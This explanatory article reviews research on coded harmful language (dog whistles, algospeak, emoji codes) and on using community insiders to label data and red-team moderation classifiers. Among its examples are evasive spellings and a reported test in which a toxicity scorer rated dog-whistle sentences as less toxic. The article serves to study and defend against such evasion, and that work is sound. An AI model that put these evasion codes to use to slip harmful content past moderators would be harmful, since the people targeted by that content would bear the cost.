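# Community insiders as annotators and red-teamers for coded harmful language

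## What is coded harmful language, and who counts as an insider?

Coded harmful language has a harmful meaning that a community knows and most outsiders miss. A coded term can be a word, a spelling, an emoji or a gesture. White supremacists, drug sellers, and people who post about self-harm or eating disorders use coded terms, sometimes to hide from moderators and sometimes to recognise one another.

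Online platforms and AI developers want software that can recognise this language, and the software learns from examples that people have labelled. Some projects therefore recruit insiders, people who know a community's language because they belong, or once belonged, to it. Insiders may work as annotators, who assign labels to texts or images, or as red-teamers, who try to make an AI system misbehave to find its faults.

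An insider may belong to the speaking community, whose members use the coded terms among themselves, or to the targeted group, the people at whom they aim hateful language. A white supremacist may recognise an antisemitic code because they use it, and a Jewish reader because it is used against them. Much of the measured evidence about insiders comes from targeted groups. The term "in-group" obscures this distinction, because studies of coded speech use it for the speaking community while many annotation studies use it for the targeted group.

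### How coded terms work

A dog whistle is an expression with an innocent public meaning and a second meaning for a chosen audience. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "cosmopolitan", which means "worldly" to most listeners and "Jewish" to some antisemites. The expression also signals who the speaker is, and listeners who recognize the signal use it to work out the second meaning. Everyone else hears the literal meaning, which the speaker can claim to have intended if challenged.

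Algospeak is altered wording that gets past automated moderation, such as "seggs" for "sex". Human readers usually understand it. Many people who use algospeak break no rules, including sex educators who use it to keep their videos online. It also appears in content that promotes eating disorders, where *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) records "th!nsp0" for "thinspo", material that presents extreme thinness as a goal. When platforms ban a spelling, users invent another. Some also use pictures and sounds, which a text filter cannot read. In the pro-eating disorder videos, for example, deer and fawns stand for frailty.

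Newly coined words have no innocent everyday meaning, so outsiders simply don't understand them. On forums for incels (short for "involuntary celibates", a misogynist online community), a "tallcel" is an incel who is tall. In *IYKYK*, de Kock, Talat and colleagues (2025) found that members build many of their words from a small stock of fragments such as "-cel" and "-maxx", which helps readers who know the fragments interpret unfamiliar words. They also point out that such vocabulary need not be hateful, since members also use it on harmless subjects to show that they belong.

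The same emoji can be harmful or harmless depending on its context. The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, examined the monkey emoji in *Emojis Targeting Black People* in February 2026. Researchers looked at the 150 public posts with the emoji that had drawn the most engagement over a year. Most used it with monkey videos, memes or pranks. In posts about Black people, it was sometimes used to compare them to animals, sometimes to draw attention to racism, and sometimes in jokes that users who seemed to be Black made about themselves.

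### Why word lists misfire and go stale

A filter that matches words or symbols cannot distinguish these uses, because they have the same form. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and warn that most of the entries also have harmless meanings, which may be more common. The glossary includes "bankers" and "goy", a Yiddish word for a non-Jew that antisemites adopted as a signal to each other.

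Ordinary words keep acquiring derogatory meanings while remaining in ordinary use. "Snowflake", for example, became a political insult but still means a snowflake. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) looked for such words, starting from 21,263 entries in existing lists of abusive vocabulary. They kept words that had both a harmless and a derogatory sense and that appeared in both old newspapers and modern posts, then filtered further for a real shift in meaning. This left 19 words, with a total of 73 neutral senses and 44 derogatory ones. These counts come from dictionary entries, so they don't measure how often people use each sense, but they do show that a moderator can learn little from the word alone.

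Lists also become outdated. "Gammon", a cut of ham, became a British political insult, and a list or model from before the change will miss the insult. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on Reddit posts dated 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o, the best on this test, scored 0.76 at identifying hateful posts from 2017 and 0.60 on those from 2022, where 1 is perfect. Newer models have since replaced all 20, so the scores are out of date, but the paper also has a more lasting finding about tests. The models that ranked high on four standard, undated hate speech benchmarks did not tend to rank high on the dated posts. The correlations were slightly negative, with margins of error wide enough to include zero.

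A coded term can stop working once it is exposed. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign ran an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black man convicted of rape and murder, and his name became a dog whistle. Critics then called the advertisement racist. Mendelsohn and colleagues traced the name through speeches in the US Congress and found that extremely conservative politicians used it at first, and much more liberal ones soon afterwards. By then, a word list that still included the name would have flagged many of the critics.

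### How people make and use labels

A labelling project begins with guidelines that define the categories and give examples. Several annotators then label each item separately. The team combines their labels, usually by majority vote, into a single "gold label" that it treats as correct. It then uses the gold labels to train a classifier (software that sorts new items into the categories) or to check a model's answers.

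Di Bonaventura and colleagues used this method in a second experiment. Three annotators marked sentences as hateful or not, and the majority vote decided the correct label. This produced an answer key of 341 sentences, each paired with a copy containing a newly coined word. The procedure is standard, but if two of the three annotators miss a code, their mistake goes into the answer key, and a model that reads the code correctly is marked wrong.

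Refreshing training data often does not correct the misreadings of the people whose decisions supply it. Meta reports in its *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025, updated April 2026) that its classifiers learn from thousands of human decisions and that it generally refreshes their training data every day. If the people making those decisions mistake a coded emoji for an innocent one, daily refreshing means the classifiers learn that mistake sooner.

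The meaning of a label depends on the annotation guidelines. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own opinions, as they would in a survey. Under prescriptive guidelines, they apply one stated rule whether or not they agree with it, which is what a platform needs when it trains software to enforce its policy. Taking a majority vote on descriptive labels defeats their purpose, because it discards the minority's opinions. When annotators disagree under prescriptive guidelines, it suggests that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule has a gap.

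An annotator has to recognise what a given item is, while a red-teamer has to think of a phrase that the system will misread. Red-teaming therefore produces a collection of failures, without an estimate of how common they are. Mendelsohn and colleagues ran a similar test automatically. They took 237 hateful sentence templates and filled the gap in each with a plain group name, a slur or a dog whistle, which gave 7,665 sentences. Perspective, a toxicity scorer from Google's Jigsaw unit, rated the dog-whistle versions as less toxic than the others. The test could include only codes that the researchers already knew.

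### Measuring agreement

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. An agreement statistic measures how far they agree beyond chance. For two annotators the usual choice is Cohen's kappa, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose that two annotators, A and B, read 100 posts and decide whether each contains a coded term. The counts are invented.

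| | B: coded | B: not coded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: coded | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A: not coded | 5 | 65 | 70 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

They agree on 15 + 65 = 80 posts, so observed agreement is 0.80. For expected agreement, suppose each assigned the same number of "coded" and "not coded" labels at random. Both would choose "coded" for 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 of the posts and "not coded" for 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.56, so expected agreement is 0.62. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38, or about 0.47. A score of 1 means full agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative score means they agree less often than expected by chance.

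Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, which is useful when people contribute unequal amounts, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) notes of crowdsourced work. Many researchers describe the scores using a scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, an orthopaedic study that uses the scale, concedes that the scale's categories are arbitrary.

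Coded terms are rare in most streams of posts, which lowers these statistics. In the invented example, if A and B instead both flag the same 2 posts, each flags 4 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 90, they agree on 92 of 100 posts but kappa falls to 0.29. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to the corrected figures for this reason.

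Guidelines also affect how much annotators agree. Röttger and colleagues gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The group that gave personal opinions on whether a post was hateful reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.20, while the group with detailed rules reached 0.78. A third group, with only a short definition of hate speech, reached 0.15, so the detail in the rules seems to have raised agreement.

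Agreement scores don't measure whether the annotators are right. Two outsiders who both take a coded use of "cosmopolitan" to mean "worldly" agree perfectly, and an insider who joins them and recognizes the coded meaning will lower the score.

### The people who get called insiders

Current members of the speaking community have the most up-to-date knowledge, but in hostile communities they also have the least reason to share it. Mendelsohn and colleagues, who describe themselves as outsiders to nearly all the groups in their glossary, wanted members to check it but saw very little incentive for them to do so, because a code stops working once it is explained. A member who did volunteer might mislead on purpose. Members may also lack the knowledge, since people sometimes repeat a dog whistle without knowing that it is one. Other speaking communities are not hostile and write in code to escape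 state censorship or to protect themselves as a minority, and explaining their code accurately could endanger them.

Formers are people who have left an extremist movement or a gang. They can explain what a term was used for inside the group as well as what it meant, and they no longer have to keep the group's secrets. But their knowledge of its vocabulary starts to go out of date once they leave. They may also want to make amends or prove their distance from the group, and either motive could lead them to read a borderline post as threatening.

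Lived experience is first-hand experience of the condition or situation that the language is about, such as self-harm or drug use. In eating-disorder videos, the word "accountability" beside certain images invites viewers to post their height and weight in the comments. Someone who has had an eating disorder may understand the appeal of that invitation better than a moderator does, but may never have seen the code, because not everyone with an eating disorder joins an online community about it. They may want harmful posts removed and also want to protect the places where people ask for help.

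Members of the targeted group know how hateful language affects them, and often know its history, but they may not know codes that the speaking community designed to slip past them. Röttger and colleagues mention one project that asked women journalists to label harassment of women journalists, and another that recruited feminist activists alongside ordinary crowd workers. These annotators have a personal stake in what a platform removes, and advocacy groups have an institutional one. CyberWell's *Policy Recommendations Regarding Meta Oversight Board Cases Involving Coded Language*, from a nonprofit that fights antisemitism online, explains codes such as "juice" and "tiny hat" and recommends how Meta should moderate them. The explanations may be entirely accurate, but a project that uses them should take into account that their source also advocates a policy.

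Outside specialists, such as scholars and clinicians, learn the language by studying it or by treating the people who use it. They are not insiders, though projects often give them the same tasks. De Kock and colleagues paid doctoral researchers in sociology who specialized in the rhetoric of the two forums under study to sort extremist vocabulary. Specialists can compare many communities and defend their reasoning in public, but they depend on language that has already become public. Mendelsohn and colleagues drew their glossary from academic papers, news coverage, blogs and public wikis, so it could not include codes that nobody had yet exposed. Specialists also have a stake in their own theories and in the importance of the threat they study.

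### Decoding a term and judging a post

Whether a word carries a hidden meaning is a separate question from whether a post should be removed. De Kock and colleagues asked their specialists a version of the first question: whether seeing someone use the word in a neutral setting would make them more inclined to think that the person belongs to the community. The answer is a matter of fact that depends on how the community uses the word, so anyone who has watched the community closely can give evidence. Whether to remove a post also depends on a rule, the likely harm, and how much weight to give free expression.

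The Oversight Board's June 2025 decision, *Symbols Adopted by Dangerous Organizations*, shows that knowing what a symbol means is not enough to judge a post that uses it. Two of the Instagram posts contained the Odal rune, a letter from an old alphabet that the Nazis appropriated and neo-Nazis still use. In one, a woman wore an iron cross with a swastika, and a T-shirt with a rifle and the slogan "Defend Europe". The other offered art prints of the rune wrapped around a sword, with a neutral-sounding account of its early history that left out the Nazis. The Board had the same knowledge of the rune in both cases, but it agreed with Meta that the post with the swastika should be removed and the one with the art prints could stay.

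Another post combined the words "Slavic Army" with the Kolovrat, a form of swastika popular with neo-Nazis and some neo-pagans. The majority of the Board found that the post glorified white nationalism. The minority would not equate Slavic pride with white nationalism, a disagreement about the meaning of the post rather than the symbol. The minority also saw no direct risk of imminent violence and thought that Meta could have shown the post to fewer people instead of deleting it, a question that knowledge of the Kolovrat would not settle.

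Meta's procedure partly merges the two questions. It sorts symbols linked to hateful groups into three lists. Reviewers treat the few notorious symbols on the first list as violations in themselves. The second list is much larger and includes the Kolovrat. Reviewers remove posts with these symbols unless the context is allowed, such as political discussion. The third is a short list of symbols with common harmless uses, such as the Odal rune, and specialist teams review the context in which they appear. Placing a symbol on a list therefore partly decides the outcome for thousands of posts in advance. The Board asked Meta to audit the lists periodically because the uses of symbols change.

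Community knowledge is of more limited use in judging whether language is harmful. Members of the targeted group can identify harm that a rule-writer would overlook, and members of the speaking community can explain what a poster probably meant, but both groups have a stake in the judgement. Detailed rules can help annotators judge consistently, but cannot supply the meaning of a code that none of them knows.

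Knowing the code may not be enough either. In the emoji cases, Meta's internal guidance already listed the monkey emoji as a possible racist comparison. Reviewers still left up a Brazilian video that likened young footballers to a monkey and an Irish comment whose writer looked forward to "glorious fun" with monkeys in the street. Meta attributed this to ambiguous context, incomplete review, misapplied guidance and faulty tools, one of which had sent the Brazilian post to a reviewer who did not know Portuguese.

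## What do insiders see that trained outsiders miss?

Social-work researchers and computer scientists at Columbia University had insiders and trained outsiders label the same public tweets from young people who indicated ties to Chicago gangs. They wanted software that would find posts expressing aggression or loss, so that outreach workers could intervene before an online quarrel led to a shooting. Loss matters because threats often follow grief. In *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth*, Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018) found that aggressive tweets became more common in the two days after expressions of loss.

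The project's insiders knew the community that used the language. Some had once belonged to it, and others lived or worked in neighbourhoods where gangs were active. The researchers did not recruit them as members of a targeted group, so the results provide little evidence of how the targets of hate speech would label it.

### How two formers trained the annotators

*Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* (Frey, Patton and colleagues, 2018) describes how the project hired two young men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs. The director of a violence-prevention organisation chose them for their past gang involvement, their exposure to violence and their willingness to take part. Both had recently completed a programme for people at risk of prison or gang involvement and still used social media to keep up with friends.

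At first the men explained too little. They didn't think of what they knew as expertise, because they had learned it by getting around their neighbourhoods. They also couldn't tell which parts of it an outsider lacked. The researchers had them annotate tweets alongside people who knew nothing about gang life, whose questions presumably showed the men what needed explaining. After practising on a test set, the men interpreted 185 tweets for the project. A team that only gives insiders a checklist could easily miss the knowledge it hired them for.

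Their interpretations became training material for social-work students, who did most of the labelling. The students also studied gang territories, news articles and YouTube videos, and practised on 100 posts and 20 accounts. They used a method called Contextual Analysis of Social Media, in which a student first writes down what a post seems to mean without context. The student then looks up unfamiliar words and emoji, and examines the author, the author's contacts, the replies and any offline event the post mentions. Finally, the student compares the two readings and records the evidence for any change.

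Two students labelled each post. When they disagreed, one of the formers or a specialist from the lab chose the more accurate reading. The formers also kept coding a random sample and answering questions. Because the researchers judged the students' accuracy against the formers' interpretations, the study cannot show how often the formers were wrong.

### What the formers supplied

Some posts that looked like threats were song lyrics. One tweet seemed to deny involvement in a killing, but the formers recognised it as a line by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Without them, the team would have labelled such posts as aggression.

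An outsider could also miss an insult. In another tweet, the author wrote that he was "Jay Smokin", which an outsider could take for a nickname and a remark about marijuana. The former gang members explained that Jay belonged to a rival gang and that the author had allegedly killed him. Calling marijuana by Jay's name, they said, insulted the rival gang and boasted about the killing. In the same tweet, the author mourned a friend whom the police had shot, so the tweet expressed both aggression and loss.

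Other insights depended on local knowledge. The formers knew that clapping hands could stand for shooting someone, that a name belonged to a person who had recently died, and that a landmark showed where a party was taking place. They also knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows support and "throwing it down" shows disrespect.

Outsiders can learn some of what insiders know. One student worked out a tweet that neither of the formers had interpreted, using two terms they had explained earlier, "clapped" (shot) and "lacking" (caught off guard). The student read it as a warning never to be in the streets without a gun. Such vocabulary carries over from one post to the next, but knowledge of who has just died or which gangs have fallen out goes out of date quickly, and the students kept going back to the formers for it.

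These examples are persuasive, but the researchers picked them to illustrate the method. The study's only numerical comparison is of part-of-speech taggers, software that marks each word as a noun, verb and so on. The project's tagger, which drew on the formers' interpretations, was 89.8% accurate on tweets held back from training, compared with 81.5% for a standard tagger that Carnegie Mellon University had built for Twitter.

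Errors fell by almost half, but the formers' help may not explain the whole reduction. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier stage of the project, when the team was already marking parts of speech in 800 of its own Chicago tweets to train the tagger. Software usually does better on the kind of text it was trained on. To isolate the formers' contribution, the team would have needed to train a second tagger on the same tweets without their help.

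### Insiders and students on the same posts

In a later study, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues measured the difference directly. They had two insiders and two social-work students label 1,851 tweets with images for aggression, loss and substance use. The insiders were a community member in his early twenties and an outreach worker in her late twenties, both African American. The researchers had asked for people who knew the local language and gang activity, which doesn't necessarily mean people who had been in a gang. One student was African American and the other was white.

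The table gives the share of tweets to which each person applied a label, and the correlations between their labels. A correlation of 1 means two sets of labels match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Label | Students' rates | Insiders' rates | Correlation between students | Correlation between insiders | Correlation between the two pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9%, 4.8% | 13.4%, 20.3% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
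| Loss | 15.9%, 15.3% | 18.6%, 11.8% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 11.7%, 17.2% | 12.6%, 12.3% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The trained students came close to the insiders on loss and substance use, but the insiders applied the aggression label several times as often. In about 95% of the disagreements between the pairs, the insiders saw aggression and the students did not.

The students' low correlation on aggression partly reflects how rarely they used the label. They disagreed on only 5.7% of tweets, compared with 13.4% for the insiders. Based on these percentages, the two students agreed that a tweet was aggressive only about 18 times in the whole collection, while the two insiders did so about 188 times.

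### Hand signs and joints

Hand gestures account for much of the gap. The two pairs disagreed about aggression in 19% of all tweets, but in about 42% of the 572 tweets whose image showed a hand gesture. A gesture did not make either student significantly more likely to see aggression. Patton and colleagues point out that recruiting more students would probably not have revealed that gestures mattered.

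Insiders saw more aggression than the student annotators in some pictures and less in others. In *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018) reviewed a tenth of the disputed tweets with the insiders. The insiders judged a picture more aggressive if it showed a sign that disrespected a particular gang, but they saw raised middle fingers as neutral, while the students considered them disrespectful.

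Disagreements in that review arose most often because the insiders recognised someone in the picture and knew the person's reputation or gang, or whether the person was dead or in prison. In interviews, the insiders also explained that a handmade card was a type people send from prison, which suggested loss, and that a set of drawn faces showed local rappers who had died violently. A dictionary of coded terms would not have helped the students interpret these pictures.

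The interviews are limited as evidence because the insiders were explaining labels they had already given and may have come up with their reasons afterwards. They also admitted to choosing some wrong labels by accident. On average they finished the whole collection within 48 hours of receiving it, which may explain these mistakes.

For substance use, the difference was reversed. When a joint was visible, the two pairs disagreed about a quarter of the time, compared with 6% overall. In roughly 95% of those disagreements, the students applied the label and the insiders did not. Perhaps the insiders found joints too ordinary to mark. But the project's written definition of substance use included images showing any drug other than alcohol and cigarettes, so the students seem to have applied it correctly.

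### Three explanations for the gap

The insiders may have labelled more tweets as aggressive because they understood them better. The pairs differed most on hand gestures, where local knowledge was most useful, which supports this explanation.

The insiders may also have had more to lose from missing a threat. Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat was a minor inconvenience for a student but could be fatal for someone an insider knew. The insiders might reasonably have flagged anything doubtful as a result. This would explain why they applied the aggression label so much more often, although it fits poorly with their relaxed view of middle-finger gestures.

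The researchers also suggest that the students may have avoided labels that reinforce stereotypes about young people of colour. Their training covered race and the ethics of studying marginalised communities. But drug use is one of those stereotypes, and the students were more willing than the insiders to label a picture showing a joint as substance use, so if they were avoiding stereotypes, they did so selectively.

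The two groups' different instructions complicate all three explanations. The researchers trained the students in a detailed procedure but did not tell the insiders how to define aggression, loss or substance use, because they wanted to learn the insiders' own definitions. The insiders' task was closer to what Röttger and colleagues call descriptive annotation. Some of the gap may therefore come from different definitions of "aggression" rather than different understandings of the posts.

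The study's results don't show which of these explanations is right. There was no independent record of what the posts' writers meant or whether violence followed, so neither pair's labels could be checked for accuracy. Each side also had only two people, and one insider applied the aggression label one and a half times as often as the other. A better test would give everyone the same definitions and ask separately what a post means and whether it is a threat. If students who had the insiders' translations still flagged fewer threats, missing knowledge could not be the whole explanation.

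### What happens to insiders' labels in a classifier

How a team combines votes determines how much of the insiders' knowledge reaches the software. Each tweet in the Chicago collection got two votes from the insiders, two from the students, and a fifth if the students disagreed. At least one person saw aggression in 457 tweets, but requiring a majority removed 60% of them, leaving 185. The same rule removed 22% of the tweets labelled as loss and 27% of those labelled as substance use.

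Blandfort and colleagues counted a tweet as aggressive if even one annotator labeled it that way. They were building a filter to find posts for social workers to read, and considered it worse to miss an important post than to include an irrelevant one. Software that deleted posts or reported their authors would need a stricter rule, because a single annotator's mistake could hurt someone.

They trained classifiers on text, images or both, and scored them by average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks relevant posts above the rest (1 is perfect). Across the three labels, the classifier using both averaged 0.60, compared with 0.51 for text alone and 0.49 for images alone. It scored 0.82 on loss but only 0.53 on aggression, where random guessing would score 0.26.

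Hand gestures also helped a classifier detect aggression. Its average precision fell by 0.09 when the researchers removed hand gestures from its input, a list of the objects and gestures that people had marked in each image. The classifier could hardly have learned this connection from the students' labels alone, because gestures had no clear effect on those labels. The software detected gestures poorly when it had to find them in the tweets by itself, with an average precision of 0.28. It also treated all gestures as one category, so it could not distinguish throwing a sign up from throwing it down.

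The software may also have learned some of the outsiders' assumptions. In one of the text classifiers, the middle-finger emoji was the strongest sign of aggression, even though the insiders considered the gesture neutral in photographs. People may use the emoji differently from the gesture. But when a single vote is enough to assign a label, the labels include the students' misreadings along with the insiders' knowledge.

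### Choosing which posts insiders should see

Insiders are scarce, and most posts don't need them. Patton and colleagues therefore tested whether software could predict where the insiders and students would disagree. They trained a simple statistical model on the first few tweets the annotators had labelled and tested it on the rest. The model used nine visual features, including handguns, joints and hand gestures.

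After only 50 tweets, the model reached an F1 score of about 0.55, against a baseline of about 0.25. The F1 score combines the share of predicted disagreements that were real with the share of real disagreements that the model found. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 posts would divide the two pairs, and that both shares equal 0.55. If the model picked 250 posts for an insider to read, about 138 of them would be disputed, compared with about 63 in a random 250.

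Adding the words of the tweets made the predictions worse, because the model learned accidental patterns from a small sample. The researchers used the 500 most common words and emoji, so better text features might have helped. People had marked the visual features in every image by hand, and a project would have to budget for that work.

The model can learn only from the kinds of disagreement in its training data. It would probably have missed the card from prison, because none of its nine features described such a card and there were too few examples to learn from. A team that uses this method should still send insiders a random sample of the posts on which it expects agreement. It should also remember that the model predicts disagreement, not who is right. The researchers proposed using the selected posts to train annotators and content moderators.

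### Young people's slang

*Understanding Gen Alpha’s Digital Language* (Mehta and Giunchiglia, 2025) extended the comparison to professional moderators and language models. It collected 100 expressions that young people born since 2010 use on gaming, video and social media platforms. The lead author, Manisha Mehta, was a middle-school pupil at the time. The study tested 24 users aged 11 to 14, 18 parents, 12 professional moderators and four language models on what each expression meant, how its meaning changed with context, and whether it could be harmful.

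| Correct answers on | Young users | Parents | Moderators | GPT-4 | Claude | Gemini | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 98.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 64.2% | 68.1% | 62.4% | 58.3% |
| Context | 96.0% | 42.0% | 45.0% | 52.3% | 56.2% | 48.7% | 42.1% |
| Possible harm | 92.0% | 35.0% | 38.0% | 38.4% | 42.3% | 36.2% | 32.5% |

The adults and models knew the meaning of most expressions but often missed how people could use them to hurt someone. "Let him cook" can encourage a skilled player or mock one who is about to fail. "Is it acoustic" sounds like a question about music, but children use it as a taunt based on the word "autistic". Moderators did only slightly better than parents, which suggests that professional experience helps little when nobody has explained the vocabulary.

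The young users' near-perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test drew heavily on their own knowledge. According to 404 Media's *AI Models And Parents Don't Understand 'Let Him Cook'*, the 24 participants were Mehta's friends and had helped to create the list of expressions. The study also judged answers by meanings that young people had validated. Children from another school or country would probably have scored lower.

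The groups also took different tests. The young users explained expressions in their own words with the help of screenshots, the parents filled in an online questionnaire, and the moderators worked through cases that focused on borderline uses. These differences could account for part of the gap between children and adults. They are a weaker explanation for why the adults and the models scored lower on recognising harm than on understanding meaning, although recognising every possible harm is also a more open-ended task than giving a definition.

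Language models did better in other research. *How do Language Models Generate Slang* (2025) cites work from 2024 in which GPT-4, Gemini and a small version of Llama 3 interpreted slang well. Newer models have replaced all the systems that Mehta and Giunchiglia tested, so those scores no longer show what current models can do. A newer model may correctly interpret every expression on the list and still miss one that children invented after it was trained.

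An annotator can also know the vocabulary without knowing the people in a conversation. Park, Gracie and colleagues (2024), in *Personally Targeted Risk vs. Humor*, asked 100 people aged 13 to 21 to share their private Instagram messages and mark those that had made them or someone else feel uncomfortable or unsafe. Six undergraduate research assistants then judged the same messages using the same definition. Of the 674 images, videos and audio messages that anyone flagged, the assistants flagged 645 and the young people flagged 41, with 12 flagged by both groups.

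In Chicago, the outsiders saw less aggression than the insiders did, but in this study they saw far more risk. The assistants often flagged sexual jokes between friends, while the young people were more concerned about harassment aimed at them personally and approaches from strangers. The assistants still missed 29 of the 41 items that the young people had flagged. The young people may have passed over some messages because they were used to them or didn't want to discuss them, so their short list is not a complete record of harm either.

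The assistants were close to the participants in age, so slang is unlikely to explain most of this gap. They did not know who was a friend and who was a stranger, or how a message had felt to the person who received it. Kim, Razi and colleagues found a similar advantage for insiders in *You Don't Know How I Feel*, where cyberbullying detection models based on the insiders' perspective found more of the bullying posts. To represent that perspective, they used the categories people had chosen for their own posts on a peer-support site. Park and colleagues caution that these categories may not match what those people considered a risk.

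## Does belonging to the targeted group change how people label?

Unlike the young people who shared their Instagram messages, members of a group targeted by hate speech rarely know who wrote the posts they label. But they may have long experience of how people talk about their group, and a personal stake in the effects of that talk. Either could consistently shift their labels in one direction.

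Researchers use the term annotator bias when someone labels honestly but differs systematically from other people. Deliberate mislabelling is a separate problem. Outsiders can be biased too, so a gap between members' and outsiders' labels doesn't show whose labels are biased.

### Missed and amplified harm

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from members and outsiders for eight targeted groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. The researchers recruited 828 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected about 40,000 labels on 6,822 posts. Three members of the group a post was about and three outsiders rated it from 1 to 5 for how toxic it would be to that group. Scores above 3 counted as toxic.

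Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" for harm that only members see and "amplified harm" for harm that only outsiders see. Both definitions are based on the assumption that the members' judgement is correct.

The direction of the disagreement depended on the targeted group. Outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than members to posts about Asian people, but higher ratings to posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. Amplified harm was also more common than missed harm for posts about Jewish people, while the two were more evenly balanced for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more alert to hatred of certain groups and so overestimate it, though they did not measure alertness. A team that hired members to catch more harm would often have got fewer toxic labels.

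Some of the 27.5% is probably chance, because each side had only three people. Suppose 30% of members and 30% of outsiders would call a post toxic, so the two groups don't differ. A majority of three would then call the post toxic about 22% of the time on each side, and the two sides would disagree about 34% of the time. Annotators often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.30 and 0.47 depending on the group. But chance alone would produce missed and amplified harm about equally often, so it doesn't explain why one was more common than the other for particular groups.

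The study provides little evidence on how people handle coded terms, such as whether a Jewish annotator would recognise a new antisemitic code. Its posts come from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, and most contain no slang. A typical post is "All Asians love kung fu movies." Anyone can understand that sentence, so the study tests how people judge harm, not whether they can decode a term.

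Suvarna and colleagues also had GPT-4o write imaginary Reddit conversations around the statements, some hostile and some benign. These make up 4,302 of the 6,822 posts. Adding the conversations reduced disagreement between group members and outsiders about posts on Asian and Black people but increased it for the other six groups, mainly because outsiders missed more harm.

The members were also a narrow sample of their groups. About 90% of the Jewish annotators were men, and 97% of the Black annotators were Christian. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, points out that comparing members with outsiders hides disagreement among members.

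### What a classifier gains from members' labels

Suvarna and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on three versions of the labels, then tested it on 669 posts they had kept out of training.

| Labels used for training | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outsiders' | 72.3% |
| Majority of members and outsiders | 74.9% |
| Members' | 75.2% |

The members' labels also served as the gold labels for the test, so "accuracy" means agreement with members. A model trained on members' labels should agree with members more than a model trained on outsiders' labels. If outsiders' labels had been the gold labels, the model trained on them could have scored higher. The result therefore doesn't show that members are better at detecting harm.

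The advantage of members' labels is also small. Training on outsiders' labels raised the score by 8 points, and switching to members' labels added 2.9 more, or about 19 posts. The gap between members' labels and the mixed majority is about two posts. On a test of this size, each score has a margin of error of roughly three points.

The model trained on members' labels also beat the untrained model on three other datasets, including one for judging whether posts break Facebook's rules. These tests avoid the circularity, but Suvarna and colleagues did not report how the model trained on outsiders' labels performed on them, so the improvement may come from training on human labels of any kind.

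Agreement with group members can still be the right goal. If a platform wants to know what Muslim users find harmful, their own answers are the obvious standard. Choosing that standard is a decision about whose judgement should count, and a team has to defend it as one. It can't use an accuracy score to do so if the score is measured against those same answers.

### Three groups rate the same comments

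An earlier study, *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022), used real comments from news sites. The researchers formed "specialised rater pools", groups of annotators chosen for a shared identity. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and a control pool was neither. Five people from each pool rated each of the 25,500 comments. The researchers drew a third of the comments from those mentioning African Americans and a third from those mentioning LGBTQ people.

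On average, the pools of raters differed very little. The control pool's odds of rating a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and did not differ significantly from those of the African American pool. The largest gap was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 0.71 times those of the African American pool. The control pool was slightly more likely than the African American pool to label a comment an insult.

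Larger disagreements on individual comments cancelled out in these averages. On about 12% of comments, each specialised pool's average toxicity score differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. Of those comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of the comments on which the averages matched. Some of these gaps must be due to chance, since two panels of five from the same pool would sometimes differ as much.

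Goyal and colleagues published examples of the sharpest disagreements, which the table paraphrases.

| Comment | Control raters who called it toxic | Members who called it toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic prediction that people will call a man who shot two police officers mentally ill, not a terrorist, because he is white | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 (African American) |
| Remark that a news story failed to mention that the killer was black and the victims white | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (African American) |
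| Sarcastic claim that Jesus told people to love their neighbours unless they are gay | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 (LGBTQ) |
| Claim that homosexuality is a deviation from normal behaviour | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 (LGBTQ) |

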